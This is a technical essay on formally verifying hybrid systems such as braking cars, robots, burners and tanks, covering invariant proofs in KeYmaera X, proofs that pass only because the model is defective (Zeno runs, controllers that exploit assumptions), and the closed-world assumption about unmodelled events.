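The proof takes the program apart. To prove a claim about a loop, the user supplies an inductive invariant, and the rule for loops produces the three checks. A choice between branches becomes one proof for each branch, and a test becomes an assumption. For the branch that accelerates, all that is left is the claim that, if $\mathit{far}$ holds and $0 \leq t \leq \varepsilon$, then

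$$(v + At)^2 \leq 2b\left(m - x - vt - \tfrac{A}{2}t^2\right).$$

This is a statement of real arithmetic, which a computer can decide with all the letters left in.

Many flows have no such convenient solution, but differential invariants can prove claims about them from the rates alone. Doyen and colleagues consider the flow $\dot{x} = x^4$, $\dot{y} = -2$ and the claim that $2x \geq 5y$ stays true once it holds. The left side changes at the rate $2x^4$, which is never negative, and the right side changes at the rate $-10$, so $2x - 5y$ always increases.

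Proving a true claim sometimes requires adding a variable. A room that starts above zero degrees and cools by $\dot{x} = -0.1x$ never reaches zero, but $x > 0$ isn't a differential invariant, because $x$ keeps falling. The proof adds a variable $y$ with $\dot{y} = 0.05y$ and chooses its initial value so that $xy^2 = 1$. The derivative of $xy^2$ is $-0.1xy^2 + 2xy \cdot 0.05y = 0$, so $xy^2$ stays equal to 1, which is only possible if $x$ is positive. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) derives more general rules that unify several kinds of certificate.

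KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. A small kernel checks every proof step, so a mistake in the tactics, the larger programs that search for proofs, can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. KeYmaera X passes the arithmetic to an outside program such as Wolfram Engine.

The arithmetic often turns out to be the bottleneck. It is decidable, but in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, report that automatic methods for it do not scale and that experts often have to simplify the formulas by hand. The other obstacle is the search for invariants, which can fail because the general problem is undecidable. (The 2026 completeness theorem of Abou El Wafa and Platzer concerns what a system can reach, so it does not remove this obstacle for safety.)

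### Robots among obstacles

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extends the car's argument to a robot that drives in curves across a floor. The robot's controller uses the dynamic window algorithm, which discards every combination of speed and curve that would not let the robot stop in time, then picks the best of the rest. The paper proves that every remaining combination is safe, so the proof holds whichever one the algorithm picks.

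At each decision, the model picks an arbitrary point as the obstacle instead of listing all the obstacles. The proof covers every choice, so it covers the nearest obstacle. For obstacles that stand still, the robot can safely accelerate under the same condition as the car, with the larger of the sideways and lengthways distances to the obstacle in place of $m - x$. To handle curves, the proof first shows that the robot's speed changes at the rate given by its acceleration, then uses this to show that the robot stays within a square around its last position, whatever curve it follows.

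Moving obstacles make it harder to say what safety means, since a person can walk into a robot that has already stopped. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove several claims, each with its own assumptions:

- **Static safety:** the robot never touches an obstacle, provided that obstacles never move.
- **Passive safety:** the robot touches nothing while it is moving, provided that no obstacle moves faster than $V$.
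- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot also leaves obstacles enough room to stop, provided that they react within a time $\tau$ and can brake at a rate of at least $b_o$.
- **Passive orientation safety:** a robot that cannot see behind itself is responsible only for what it can see.

For this car and a pedestrian who may approach at 1.5 metres per second, passive safety requires a distance of $17.35 + 1.5 \times 2.7 = 21.4$ metres, since the car may need 2.7 seconds to stop. If the pedestrian takes a second to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, the friendly version adds another 2.25 metres. The friendly version's claim contains a diamond as well as a box, because it must also state that the obstacle has some way to stop without a collision.

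The proof also covers errors in the robot's sensors and brakes. If the robot knows its position only to within some margin, it has to add that margin to the distance. All the bounds are symbols, so a designer can insert the figures for a particular robot, but the proof does not cover mistakes made in doing so. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 metre per second, with braking and acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the paper lists a safe distance of 0.61 metres. The verified formula gives 1.70 metres. The paper's figure is the one for stationary obstacles, apparently copied by mistake.

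Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. It automated 85% of the proof steps, and most of the others were simple arithmetic. That percentage understates the human contribution, because the proof depended on invariants that people supplied.

### Recent case studies

A theorem about a model does not show that the software in the vehicle behaves like the model. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, addresses this gap for the controller that steers a vehicle along a list of waypoints in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The controller's steering and speed calculations are too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii replaced them with a model that allows any curve and any acceleration meeting certain conditions. He proved in KeYmaera X that the model stays within a narrow band around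 the arc to its target and can reach the target at about the right speed.

The proof assumes that the vehicle moves like an ideal bicycle, that its acceleration stays within 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction, and that the controller acts at least every 0.03 seconds. It also assumes that any waypoints that come up on the way lie near the arc. The model contains no other road users, so the theorem is about following a path, not avoiding collisions.

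Ishii then checked how often simulated drives through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo met the conditions. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 84% of the stretches met all the conditions in a simple simulator and 77% in a more detailed one. Every stretch that met them reached its target. The theorem does not apply to the others, some of which involved accelerations of up to 2.5. He left out the drives that failed and produced no logs, so the theorem probably covers a somewhat smaller share of all driving.

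Another approach is to verify the software itself. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) describes a car that approaches a stop sign under the control of a Java program. One prover, KeY, handles the Java code and another, KeYmaera X, handles the motion. The new logic combines their results into one theorem about the whole system. The theorem doesn't assume that the code matches a simplified controller, but it still assumes that the car accelerates exactly as the program commands and that the program runs at least once every $T$ seconds.

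### Invariants and reachable sets compared

Proving safety with invariants takes more thought than computing reachable sets, because it requires an idea about why the system is safe, while a flowpipe program needs the model, its numerical values and some settings. Proofs also have to be maintained as the prover changes. The model Ishii adapted already had a proof, but it relied on tactics that recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer offer, so he had to prove the properties again from scratch.

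In return, an invariant often proves much more. The car's formula holds for all time and for every combination of speed, brakes and delay, so an engineer who fits better brakes only has to insert a new number. A flowpipe usually covers one range of values up to a time limit and must be recomputed after any change to the design. But flowpipes work with far more variables. One program handled a heat problem with 125,000 variables, whereas Cao and colleagues call a problem with five or more variables high-dimensional, and only 25 of their 105 problems are that large.

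The two approaches can be combined. Doyen and colleagues point out that a program can stop computing a flowpipe once the whole set has entered a region proved invariant. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) turns the results of a Taylor-model computation into proofs that KeYmaera X can check, so nobody has to trust the program that computed them. Its test problems include the enzyme model up to time 20. The proofs hold only up to the time bound of the underlying computation.

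The methods also differ in what an engineer learns from a failure. When a flowpipe touches the bad set, the program can report when and along which path, and the engineer can simulate that path to see whether the danger is real. When a proof by invariants fails, the engineer learns which check does not hold and often gets a state that violates it. Suppose the engineer forgets the delay and lets the car accelerate whenever it has $v^2/2b$ metres to spare. The second check then fails for a car that is 10 metres away at 10 metres per second. The error is real, and the inequality that the prover could not establish is the missing condition, which requires 17.35 metres at that speed.

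But the state that violates a check may also be one that no run reaches, like the tank that is full just as the monitor gives its signal. In that case the system is fine and the candidate needs strengthening. The engineer has to find out separately whether the state is reachable. An automatic search that finds nothing is even less informative. If there is no sum-of-squares certificate of degree 4, there may be one of degree 6, or the system may be unsafe.

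## Proofs that succeed because the model is defective

A safety property is a claim about every run of a model, so removing runs can never make it false. For example, a model that never leaves its initial states satisfies every safety property that holds in those states. Logicians call such a claim vacuously true. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the machine is safe, because the machine has runs that the model lacks.

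The proof that the looser thermostat keeps the room between 18 and 22 degrees used the location invariants and the direction in which the temperature moves, but not the guards. If we delete the transition that turns the heater on, every step of the proof still holds. The room cools to 18 degrees, where the location invariant forbids further cooling and no jump is available. Time cannot advance past that point in the model, so the temperature never falls below 18 degrees.

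### Time that stops

The same mistake is easy to make with the braking car. Suppose the modeller lets its flow continue only while $x \leq m$, perhaps because a car cannot drive through a wall. A car without brakes that starts 10 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second reaches it after one second. No more time can pass in the model, so the car stays there with its speed still at 10 metres per second. Only the flow changes the car's position, so the claim $x \leq m$ holds whatever the controller does.

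The condition $v \geq 0$ in the original model looks similar but is legitimate, because it removes only runs that a real car doesn't have. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, give the corresponding rule that a test in a hybrid program should fail only where the real system could not continue either. Even $v \geq 0$ needs care, because in the model no time can pass while a stopped car keeps braking. The car's program therefore has a branch that sets the acceleration to 0 once the car has stopped.

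Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays*, gives an example in which the modeller has a plausible reason for the bad condition. A paddle should keep the height $h$ of a bouncing ball from exceeding 5 metres by hitting the ball back down when it is between 4 and 5 metres high. Since a flow may last any length of time, the model has runs in which the ball passes through that zone before the controller acts. To prevent this, the modeller lets the flow continue only while $h \leq 5$. The safety claim is now provable, but it would be provable even without the paddle. Platzer calls the model "trivially safe".

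His repair adds a second flow, with the same equations, for a ball at $h \geq 5$. Both conditions must include the height of exactly 5 metres. If the second condition were $h > 5$, no run could pass from one flow to the other, and the ball would stop at 5 metres as before.

The repaired model exposes an error in the controller that the first model had hidden. The controller can hit the ball twice at the same height, with no time in between. The first hit sends the ball down, and the second sends it up again and past 5 metres. If the controller hits the ball only when it isn't falling, the claim becomes true and Platzer can prove it. In *Events & Responses*, the slides for a later version of the lecture, Platzer warns against writing programs "for another universe".

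### Infinitely many jumps in finite time

A run can also jump forever without reaching the time at which the system would become unsafe. *Hybrid Systems: Modeling, Analysis and Control* (Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry, 2008) shows this with two leaking tanks that share one tap. Whenever a tank's water level falls to its minimum, the controller moves the tap to that tank. The claim is that neither tank's level ever falls below its minimum.

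Suppose each tank loses half a litre per minute and the tap supplies three quarters of a litre per minute. Tank 1 starts at its minimum, with the tap running into it, and Tank 2 starts one litre above its minimum. Tank 2 reaches its minimum after 2 minutes, by which time Tank 1 has gained half a litre. The tap moves to Tank 2, and Tank 1 is back at its minimum 1 minute later. The next intervals last 0.5 minutes, 0.25 minutes and so on. All the intervals together add up to 4 minutes, so the model makes infinitely many jumps within 4 minutes and never reaches any later time.

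Both levels are at or above their minimum in every reachable state, so the claim is provable. But the real tanks lose a quarter of a litre more per minute than they receive. The spare litre is gone after 4 minutes, and then the levels fall below the minimum.

Engineers call such a run Zeno. Lygeros et al. point out that Zeno runs do not occur in physical systems and come from models that are too abstract. The model here is unrealistic because its tap moves instantly. If the tap takes 6 seconds to move, Tank 2 falls 0.05 litres below its minimum at the first switch, and the analysis detects this.

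One Zeno component stops time for every other component in the model. Suppose a ball falls from 5 metres under gravity of 10 metres per second squared and keeps half its speed at each bounce. It lands after 1 second, and its bounces last 1, 0.5, 0.25 seconds and so on, so they all end within 3 seconds of the drop. If a modeller combines this ball with the gas burner, no run of the product lasts longer than 3 seconds. Even a burner that leaks without a pause then satisfies the claim about intervals of 60 seconds or more.

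### Conditions that contradict each other

The parts of a model can each be consistent and still contradict one another when combined. In the railway crossing, the controller has 9.8 seconds from the train's approach to order the gate to close, and the gate has to take the transition "lower" at the same instant as the order. If the modeller forgets to give the open gate that transition, time stops after 9.8 seconds, because the controller may not wait any longer and cannot jump alone. The fastest train has then covered 490 metres and is still 510 metres from the gate. The claim that the gate is closed whenever a train is within 10 metres therefore holds, because no train ever gets that close.

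Hybrid programs can have the same defect in their assumptions. A program often picks an arbitrary value and then tests whether it meets an assumption. If two assumptions conflict, no value passes both tests, so the program discards every run that enters the loop. Only the runs that skip the loop remain, and they end in their initial state.

### Runs that can always continue

Alur and colleagues define a condition that rules out every one of these defects that stops time. A run diverges if it is infinite and its durations add up to infinity. A hybrid system is nonzeno if every finite run can be extended to a divergent run, so time can continue forever whatever has happened so far. The thermostat without its switch, the car that freezes at the wall, the two tanks and the faulty crossing all violate this condition.

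Requiring infinite runs would not be enough. Every location in the 1995 definition has a stutter transition, so a run can take that transition infinitely many times while the car is frozen at the wall. The run is infinite, but its durations add up to one second.

A nonzeno system may still have Zeno runs. The controller of the braking car, for instance, may make infinitely many decisions at the same instant. This does no harm, because time could have passed after any of them. (Lygeros and his co-authors use the word more strictly and call an automaton Zeno if even one of its runs is.)

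The nonzeno condition requires only one divergent continuation, so a model can satisfy it while lacking the continuations in which the machine fails.

### A faulty controller with a valid proof

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how this can happen in a model of automated driving. The car has to stop before an obstacle at position $x_c$. Their hybrid program repeats four steps:

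1. The environment, *env*, places the obstacle anywhere that leaves the car room to stop: $x_c - x \geq v^2/2b$, where $b$ is the car's normal braking power.
2. The ordinary driving software, *aux*, requests any acceleration from $-b$ to $A$.
3. The safety controller, *ctrl*, lets the request through if it considers it safe, and otherwise brakes harder than $b$.
4. The car, *plant*, moves for at most $T$ seconds.

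The assumption in the first step seems fair, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car. The fault is in the third step. The controller checks only that the car would not pass the obstacle within the next $T$ seconds, even at full acceleration. It ignores the distance the car would then need to stop.

In their example $b = 3$, $A = 2$ and $T = 1$. The car stands still, 1 metre from the obstacle. Full acceleration would take it exactly 1 metre in one second, so the controller lets through a request for 1.8 metres per second squared. A second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. It has 0.1 metres left but would need 0.16 metres to stop, even braking at 10 metres per second squared.

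KeYmaera X nevertheless proves the car safe. At the start of the next round, the environment has to place the obstacle again, and the assumption requires at least $1.8^2/6 = 0.54$ metres between it and the car. The program discards every run in which the obstacle stays where it was. In the remaining runs, the obstacle moves out of the way whenever the car comes too close. The theorem is therefore true of the model but doesn't hold for a car that approaches a parked lorry. The model passes the nonzeno test because time never stops in it.

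Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller. The second error they describe is an unchallenged controller, which the assumptions never require to act. They add a requirement that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance within $T$ seconds. Since the obstacle is always at least that far away, the car cannot hit it during the round, whatever the safety controller does. The proof therefore succeeds again, even though the controller still has the same fault.

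This second model is even more vacuous. The car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the requirement prevents it from accelerating and it never moves.

### Conditions that expose the fault

For the exploiting controller, Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition on the inductive invariant $\zeta$. The modeller first writes down a relation $R$ between the present obstacle position $e$ and the next one $e_1$, listing the moves that must always be possible. In the example, an obstacle may always stay put or move away. The condition is that for every state $s$ of the car and all positions $e$ and $e_1$,

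$$\zeta(s, e) \wedge R(e, e_1) \;\rightarrow\; \langle \mathit{env} \rangle\, (e = e_1).$$

From every state in the invariant, the environment must therefore have some run that makes the listed move. Their first theorem shows that if this holds and each round preserves the invariant, the proof does not depend on an obstacle moving out of the way.

The faulty proof used the invariant $x \leq x_c$, which fails the condition because it contains the state with 0.1 metres left, where the obstacle is not allowed to stay put. The braking car's invariant, $v^2 \leq 2b(x_c - x)$, meets the condition, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the proof fails, as it should. A corrected controller uses the braking car's condition for accelerating, which from rest requires the obstacle to be at least $1 + 2^2/6 \approx 1.67$ metres away. KeYmaera X proves this controller safe with the stronger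 invariant.

For the unchallenged controller, the test is to delete the controller and see whether the proof still works. The controller matters only if some state in the invariant satisfies

$$\langle \mathit{env}; \mathit{aux}; \mathit{plant} \rangle\, \neg\zeta,$$

meaning that without the controller, the car could leave the invariant. Their second theorem gives a condition that implies this and that helps to locate the problem in a large model.

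The ordinary proof with $x \leq x_c$ succeeds for both faulty models and the corrected one, but only the corrected model also meets the two extra conditions. A longer version of the paper, *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024), shows that an existing model of the European Train Control System meets both conditions.

That version also discusses a simpler way to fix the first error, by letting the environment do nothing. The program then always has a run in which the obstacle stays where it is, so the faulty controller fails. This is common advice for writing such models, but a model with several interacting assumptions may need a more complicated default.

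The problem also occurs in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a controller from a specification of the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". A controller can satisfy such a specification by forcing the environment to break its assumptions. A runtime monitor that checks the assumptions during operation is not enough, because it would raise the alarm when the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle, after the unsafe decision.

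### What each check misses

The table applies four checks to the frozen car, the two tanks and the two faulty driving models.

| Check | Defects it exposes | Defects it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Some run reaches a desired state, such as driving at 10 metres per second | car that never moves | frozen car, retreating obstacle |
| Another second can pass from every reachable state | frozen car, two tanks | car that never moves, retreating obstacle |
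| The proof fails without the controller | frozen car, car that never moves | retreating obstacle |
| The obstacle may always stay where it is | retreating obstacle | frozen car, car that never moves |

The first check is to prove a diamond formula, which states that some run reaches a target, and its value depends on the target. Selvaraj and colleagues note that proving that some run ends in a safe state does not help with the unchallenged controller. A car that never moves is always in a safe state. A more demanding target, such as stopping within a metre of the obstacle, tests more of the model, but one successful run still shows nothing about the others.

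The second check implies that the system is nonzeno, because if another second can always pass, time can advance without bound. Lygeros et al. give a condition that is easier to check: wherever a flow is about to leave its location invariant, some guard must hold and the jump must lead to an allowed state. An engineer can test this on an overapproximation of the reachable states, without knowing the exact set. The condition detects the defect in the thermostat without a switch but misses the one in the two tanks, where a jump is always available but total elapsed time stays bounded.

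Deleting the controller can also raise a false alarm. The proof for the sound thermostat still goes through without the switch, because the location invariant takes the place of the controller's decision. In the driving model, the check can miss a defect, because the model passes if the controller matters in even one state, including a state that no run reaches.

The last check covers only the moves that the modeller has listed. In the driving example, the list contains obstacles that stand still or move away, so the check does not detect assumptions that rule out an obstacle rolling towards the car.

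## The closed-world assumption about events

Even after an engineer repairs every defect in the previous section, so that time always advances, the controller matters and obstacles may stay where they are, the real machine can encounter an event for which the model has no transition. Writing out the argument that leads from the proof to the machine helps show how a missing event affects a safety proof.

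### From the proof to the machine

The argument has two premises:

1. No run of the model reaches the bad set.
2. Every behaviour of the machine and its surroundings corresponds to a run of the model.

The machine therefore never enters a bad state. If it did, then by the second premise some run of the model would reach the bad set, and the first premise excludes such runs.

The proof methods in the earlier sections are all ways to establish the first premise, which is mathematical. The second premise compares a model with a physical object. *Hybrid I/O Automata* defines a similar comparison between two models, in which one automaton implements another if the second can match all of the first's externally visible behaviour. A relation called a simulation is enough to prove this. The second premise has the same form, but with a machine in place of the first automaton. Because a machine has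 no mathematical definition to use in a proof, engineers have to support the premise with measurements, tests and judgement.

The second premise also covers the machine's own software. The automaton models the program as well as the physical world, so the result applies to a model of the program and not to the code that runs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists this among the drawbacks of using hybrid automata to check how autonomous systems make decisions.

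Mitsch and Platzer (2016) acknowledge in *ModelPlex* that any model of a physical system necessarily deviates from the real world, and that the proved properties are guaranteed for the real system only if it fits the model.

### Five ways for the second premise to fail

The braking car from the section on invariants illustrates the parts of the second premise. It drives at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and may accelerate at 2 m/s², and its controller makes a decision at least every half second. The car needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at once, and up to 17.35 metres if it has just started to accelerate.

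| Part of the premise | How it can fail for the car |
|---|---|
| The model has enough variables | The brakes weaken as they heat up, and the model has no variable for their temperature |
| The model includes every kind of event that matters | A crate falls off a lorry and lands in front of the car |
| The flows cover the real motion | On a slope the brakes deliver 4.5 instead of 5, so the car needs 11.1 metres to stop |
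| The machine starts in one of the model's initial states | The driver switches the controller on 8 metres from the obstacle |
| The guards test the true values | The sensor shows 18 metres when the distance is 16.5, so the car accelerates and hits the obstacle at 2.9 metres per second |

Mitsch and Platzer list similar ways in which a real system can depart from its model, including faults, uncertain sensor readings, disturbed actuators, idealised laws of motion and unrealistically strong assumptions about how other agents behave. Faults and the actions of other agents mostly belong in the row about events.

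The rows overlap. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) sorts the assumptions behind proofs about machines with neural-network controllers into three categories and notes that an assumption can belong to more than one. For example, a modeller can cover a wet patch on the road either as an event, by adding a transition to a location with weaker brakes, or in the flows, by letting the braking power vary between 6 and 8 at every moment, as in the earlier wet-road model.

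The closed-world assumption about events holds if the model represents, in some form, every kind of event that can affect safety. The model needs no transition for a sparrow landing on the car's roof, but only because someone has judged that this does not affect safety.

The closed-world assumption restricts a hybrid automaton because a change can occur in a run only if some transition or flow produces it. The automaton of Alur and colleagues has a finite set of transitions, and Henzinger's definition also includes a finite set of events that label them. The restriction does not come from this finiteness, since a single transition can put an obstacle at any of infinitely many positions.

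### Where the name comes from

In their 1995 paper, Alur and colleagues describe a hybrid system as "a discrete program with an analog environment", so the environment is part of the model. They do not use the phrase "closed world".

The phrase comes from work on databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, used it for the rule that if a program cannot prove a fact from the database, it takes the fact to be false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, the program concludes that the flight does not connect them. The rule means that the database does not have to list negative facts. In Reiter's example with four teachers and three students, the database lists only the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student, and the program infers that the teacher does not teach the student in the other eight.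 He warns that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain". Under the alternative, the open-world assumption, an agent does not know everything and so cannot conclude anything from a failure to prove, as the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains.

Reiter's rule and the assumption about events both treat anything not written down as not the case. Reiter's program uses its rule to draw additional conclusions from what its database leaves out. A hybrid automaton needs no such rule because its definition determines its runs, so a proof about those runs is correct even if the modeller forgot something. The assumption is needed only when someone applies the proof to a machine.

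The rule is also safer for an airline than the assumption is for a car, because the airline decides which flights exist, while nobody decides what can happen on a road. The airline's database is therefore a good source on which flights don't exist.

Reiter's version also affects robots, because classical planning programs rely on it. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, call it incompatible with a robot that perceives its surroundings incompletely. In their system, a language model proposes a plan for a household task and a logic program checks the plan under the open-world assumption. If a missing fact leaves the safety of a step undecided, the system asks the user. This deals with missing facts, but someone still has to write the rules that make a fact relevant. For example, the system can ask whether a pot is metal because it has a rule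 about metal in microwaves. When Wu and colleagues drew up rules from a wide range of safety documents, they found that existing benchmarks left out whole kinds of hazard, including chemicals and food safety.

### Neighbouring ideas

The closed-world assumption differs from the idea of a closed system, which nothing enters from outside. Alur and colleagues (1995) give the example of a billiard table on which a grey ball, once struck, rolls and rebounds forever. Their model has four locations, one for each combination of directions. Nothing in the model comes from outside, but a player's sleeve could still brush the real ball.

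Many models of machines are closed in this sense because they contain the machine's surroundings. *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, 2011) describes a model that includes both the controller and the plant, which is the physical environment the controller operates in. An open system, such as a hybrid I/O automaton, may receive inputs from an environment that the modeller has not described. The modeller has still fixed the possible kinds of input, so a proof about an open system also needs the closed-world assumption.

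Nondeterminism is another neighbour. Henzinger's looser thermostat has a transition that turns the heater on but leaves its exact time open. A relay that dies is a different matter, because the model has no transition for it at any time. (Reiter's rule, incidentally, copes badly with open alternatives. If a database records only that someone is in one of two cities, a program that follows the rule can prove neither location and concludes that the person is in neither, which contradicts the record. A hybrid automaton simply has two transitions.)

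The section on precision covered numerical error, a related problem. The redesigned water tank's margin allows for a pump that is slow to stop, but not for one that never stops.

### Why runs can be removed but not added

Removing runs from a safe model cannot make it unsafe, but adding even one can, because the new run may reach the bad set. A proof about the old model does not cover the new run.

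This is why the second premise requires inclusion in one direction only, so the model may have runs that the machine lacks. For example, a safety proof for a model of a leaking burner also covers a burner that never leaks. Extra runs can cause false alarms, while missing runs can lead to what Metzger, Schmitt and Schwenger (2021), in *Conservative Hybrid Automata from Development Artifacts*, call "formally verified, but unsafe systems". A modeller who is unsure whether a run is possible should therefore include it.

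In the 1995 framework, every run of a product of automata is also a run of each component, so combining automata cannot give a component a run that it lacked. A modeler who writes a separate automaton for a failure and combines it with the model can therefore easily think the failure has been added when it hasn't.

### A burner whose leak detector fails

The proof for the gas burner, for example, assumes that something detects and stops any leak within 1 second. The automaton expresses this assumption as the location invariant $x \leq 1$.

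The requirement allows at most 3 seconds of leaking in a minute. If the detector fails during a leak, the real burner violates this requirement as soon as the leak has lasted longer than 3 seconds. The proof and every polyhedron that the computer found are still correct for the automaton, because it has no run with a leak longer than one second.

An engineer who thinks of this failure might model the detector as a second automaton with a "working" and a "broken" location, and let the burner end a leak only by a transition shared with the working detector. If the detector breaks during a leak, the burner in the model can no longer take that transition, but its location invariant still limits the leak to one second. Time in the model therefore stops when the leak reaches one second, and the claim about leaking remains provable for the reason described in the previous section.

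To represent the failure, the engineer has to move the one-second limit from the burner to the detector, so that it applies only while the detector works. A run can then leak for a minute. At that point $20z$ is 1,200 and $y$ is 60, so the analysis finds a bad state and the first premise is false.

That result lets the engineer improve the design, for example by adding a valve that shuts off the gas unless the detector confirms every half second that all is well. The new model is safe again, but it has no transition for a valve that sticks. The engineer can add that too, but each addition covers only one more kind of event, and none shows that the model includes every kind that could occur.

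### An obstacle that appears 12 metres ahead

The car's obstacle stays at one position $m$ throughout each run, so it is there from the start, and the controller takes it into account in every decision.

Suppose instead that the road is clear and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. The controller decides to accelerate, and immediately afterwards a crate lands 12 metres ahead. By the next decision, half a second later, the car has covered 5.25 metres and reached 11 metres per second. It needs 12.1 metres to stop but has only 6.75 left, so it hits the crate at about 7.3 metres per second.

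When the crate lands, the inequality on which the proof rests is true, since $v^2 = 100$ and $2b(m - x) = 120$. The car could therefore stop if it braked immediately. In the model, the inequality is enough for safety because the controller accelerates only if the car will still have room to stop at its next decision. At this speed the controller requires 17.35 metres of clear road before accelerating, so it would not have accelerated if the crate had been there at the decision. The crate puts the real car into a state that no run of the model reaches, 12 metres from an obstacle with half a second of acceleration still to come.

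Whether the car crashes depends on when the crate lands as well as how far away it lands. If the crate lands just before a decision, the car brakes and stops 2 metres short. With these numbers, the car crashes if the crate lands more than about 0.14 seconds before the next decision, because the car keeps accelerating until then.

In the model by Selvaraj and colleagues, described in the previous section, the environment can put the obstacle somewhere new at the start of every round, as long as it leaves the car enough distance to brake. With the numbers used here, that distance is 10 metres, so a crate can appear 12 metres ahead at the moment of a decision. If it lands at that distance just after the decision, then by the next round it is 6.75 metres from a car that now needs 12.1 metres to stop. The model has no run in which a crate lands then, so whether it covers a crate 12 metres ahead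 depends on when in the half-second round the crate lands.

### The dilemma

Selvaraj and colleagues restrict the environment because no controller can stop a moving car in time if an obstacle appears right in front of it. This leaves the modeller with two options, neither of which gives an unconditional guarantee.

Suppose the model allows an obstacle to appear at any distance at any time. A car moving at any speed $v > 0$ needs at least $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so whatever the controller does, the model has a run in which an obstacle appears at half that distance and the car hits it. Only a car that never moves can be proved safe in such a model.

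An engineer can prove a moving car safe if the model rules out obstacles that appear too close, but the proof holds only if no such obstacle appears.

Driving slowly reduces what the condition has to exclude but does not eliminate it. At 1 metre per second, the car's formula requires a distance of 1.15 metres instead of 17.35, and the required distance reaches zero only if the car stands still and stays there.

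The choice arises for physics as well as for obstacles. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system may deviate arbitrarily far from the model, so a proof about the real system needs some limit on the deviation.

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) encountered both sides of the dilemma with a cruise control program. The program receives four signals, which indicate that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. They wanted to prove, roughly, that the car always either brakes or comes to classify the situation as safe again.

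Their first model allowed every combination of signals. The original program passed after the checker explored 949 states in about 20 minutes. Their second model assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. This cut the work to 355 states and less than 5 minutes, which shows that excluding events is tempting in practice as well as logically necessary.

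A different flaw in the original program was that it could override the driver. Ferrando and colleagues changed it so that the driver's pedal always takes priority. The new program fails in the first model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in a dangerous situation prevents the car from ever braking. It passes in the second, where no driver does this. In a motorway simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions caused a crash. The checker made no error, and the proof succeeded only because the second model left out a kind of event that the simulator allowed.

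### Is a conditional proof enough?

Defenders of verification can reply that every engineering calculation is conditional. A bridge is safe up to a stated load, and nobody thinks the calculation worthless because a heavier lorry might come. A series of tests is conditional too, on the real world resembling the tests, and people seldom write that condition down. A formal proof does better, because the theorem contains its conditions. Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, writes a typical safety theorem as

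$$A \rightarrow [(\mathit{ctrl}; \mathit{plant})^*]\, S,$$

where $A$ is the list of conditions and $S$ the safety claim. His note on $A$ reads "Proof, so can't forget condition." (He adds that conditions can be so strict that nobody could ever turn the machine on.)

In an example from Mitsch and Platzer, a tank holds at most $m$ litres, and at each decision a controller chooses a flow $f$ small enough that the tank will not overflow within $\varepsilon$ seconds. If the tank has room for 1 litre and $\varepsilon$ is 1 second, the controller may choose 1 litre per second. The tank would then overflow if the next decision came after 2 seconds, so the proof fails unless the engineer explicitly limits the time between decisions.

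Suppose someone empties a 10-litre bucket into the tank. In the model, only the flow, $\dot{x} = f$, changes the water level. The theorem lists no condition about buckets, and the proof goes through without one. A prover reveals the need for a condition when some run of the model would break the claim without it. No run includes an event that is missing from the model, so such an event can't make the proof fail. The engineer can't write the event into $A$ without having thought of it. Nor can the engineer add a general condition that nothing else relevant happens, because the formulas of a proof can only mention the model's own variables.

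A condition can answer part of this objection by describing an effect instead of a cause. The burner's one-second condition covers every leak, whatever caused or prolonged it. If damage to the detector's cable let a leak last longer than a second, the condition would be false even if the modellers had never considered that kind of damage. Likewise, the condition that an obstacle always leaves the car its braking distance covers crates, children and deer. The modeller therefore needs only a limit on how the world can affect the model's variables, not a list of everything in the world.

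Conditions of this kind leave two gaps. First, an event can cause harm through something the model does not measure. If gas escapes from the supply pipe in the cellar, the burner's stopwatch $z$ does not count it, and every condition of the theorem may hold while the house fills with gas. Second, to judge whether every leak stops within a second, an engineer has to ask what could keep one going, and so needs the list of causes again. Engineers can state the condition without anticipating every event, but an event nobody thought of can still make it false without anyone having reason to suspect it.

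The defence is therefore right about the theorem, and the objection applies to how confident anyone can be in the machine. That confidence can be roughly bounded. Once the first premise is proved, an accident can happen only if the second fails, so accidents are at most as frequent as those failures. If something outside the model that could cause harm happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, the proof alone cannot support a claim of fewer than one accident in that time. The true rate may be much lower, because many such events end harmlessly, as when the crate lands just before a decision.

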